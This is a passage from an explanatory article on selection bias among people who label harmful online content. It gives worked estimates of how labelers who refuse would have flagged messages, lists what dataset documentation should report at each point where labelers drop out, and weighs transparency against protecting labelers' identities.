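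Suppose people in the town flag milder versions at the same rates as the early questions. Willing labelers then flag 30% of the originals and 24% of the milder versions, and refusers flag 37.3% of the milder versions. If the collector assumes that the ratio between versions is the same for everyone, refusers would flag 46.7% of the originals, and the town's rate would be 40%. If the collector instead assumes that the six-point difference is the same for everyone, refusers would flag 43.3%, and the town's rate would be 38%. Both estimates of the town's rate are much better than the 30% from willing labelers alone.

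This approach works less well when the exact wording matters. For example, replacing a coded insult with a description of its meaning explains the code to people who would otherwise have missed it. For these messages, a collector may have to rely on a few willing people who know the code, and acknowledge that their views may not be typical.

### What the documentation should report

Other researchers can look for selection bias only if the collector publishes enough about who dropped out and when. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) lists questions for documenting data from online platforms. The questions cover the target population and how the collector recruited, instructed and paid labelers and combined their labels. They also cover whether the data include information for adjusting results to the target population, but not how many potential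 labelers refused.

A fuller record would cover each point at which people can drop out.

| Point | What to report |
|---|---|
| Joining | Target population, where the collector advertised, the pay, and how many people saw and answered the invitation |
| Eligibility | Each rule and how many people it excluded |
| Opt-in choice | Exact warning, what people lost by refusing, and how many refused |
| Entry test | Questions, who wrote the answer key, and how many people failed or didn't take the test |
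| Leaving | When each person left, how many labels they had given, and any reason |
| Skipping | How often people skipped each message, and any reasons |
| Quality checks | Each rule, how many people it removed, and their labels in a separate file |
| Aggregation | Individual labels, the method of combining them, and any weights |

The answers to the early questions can show where the pool changed. Suppose 1,000 people in the town answer them and flag 32% on average. The 600 who agree to label harmful content had flagged 27%, the 520 who pass the entry test had flagged 26%, and the 400 still labeling at the end had flagged 24%. Most of the drop happened at the opt-in choice, so an easier entry test wouldn't help much.

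Polling gives some reason to publish such details. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite evidence that American polling firms have been more accurate than others if they belong to a transparency program, which requires them to disclose how they recruit and weight respondents. This may be because careful firms are more willing to join, but membership still helps readers choose which polls to trust.

Detailed records can also identify labelers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* summarizes its six labelers' ages, sexes, first languages and employment. It also keeps their original numbering, so readers can see that two of the original eight were excluded after a qualification round. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) withholds individual identity details for its nine volunteers because they worked together. With pools this small, a collector can publish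 totals and give individual records only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential. Counts of refusals and skips don't identify anyone, so even a small project can publish them.
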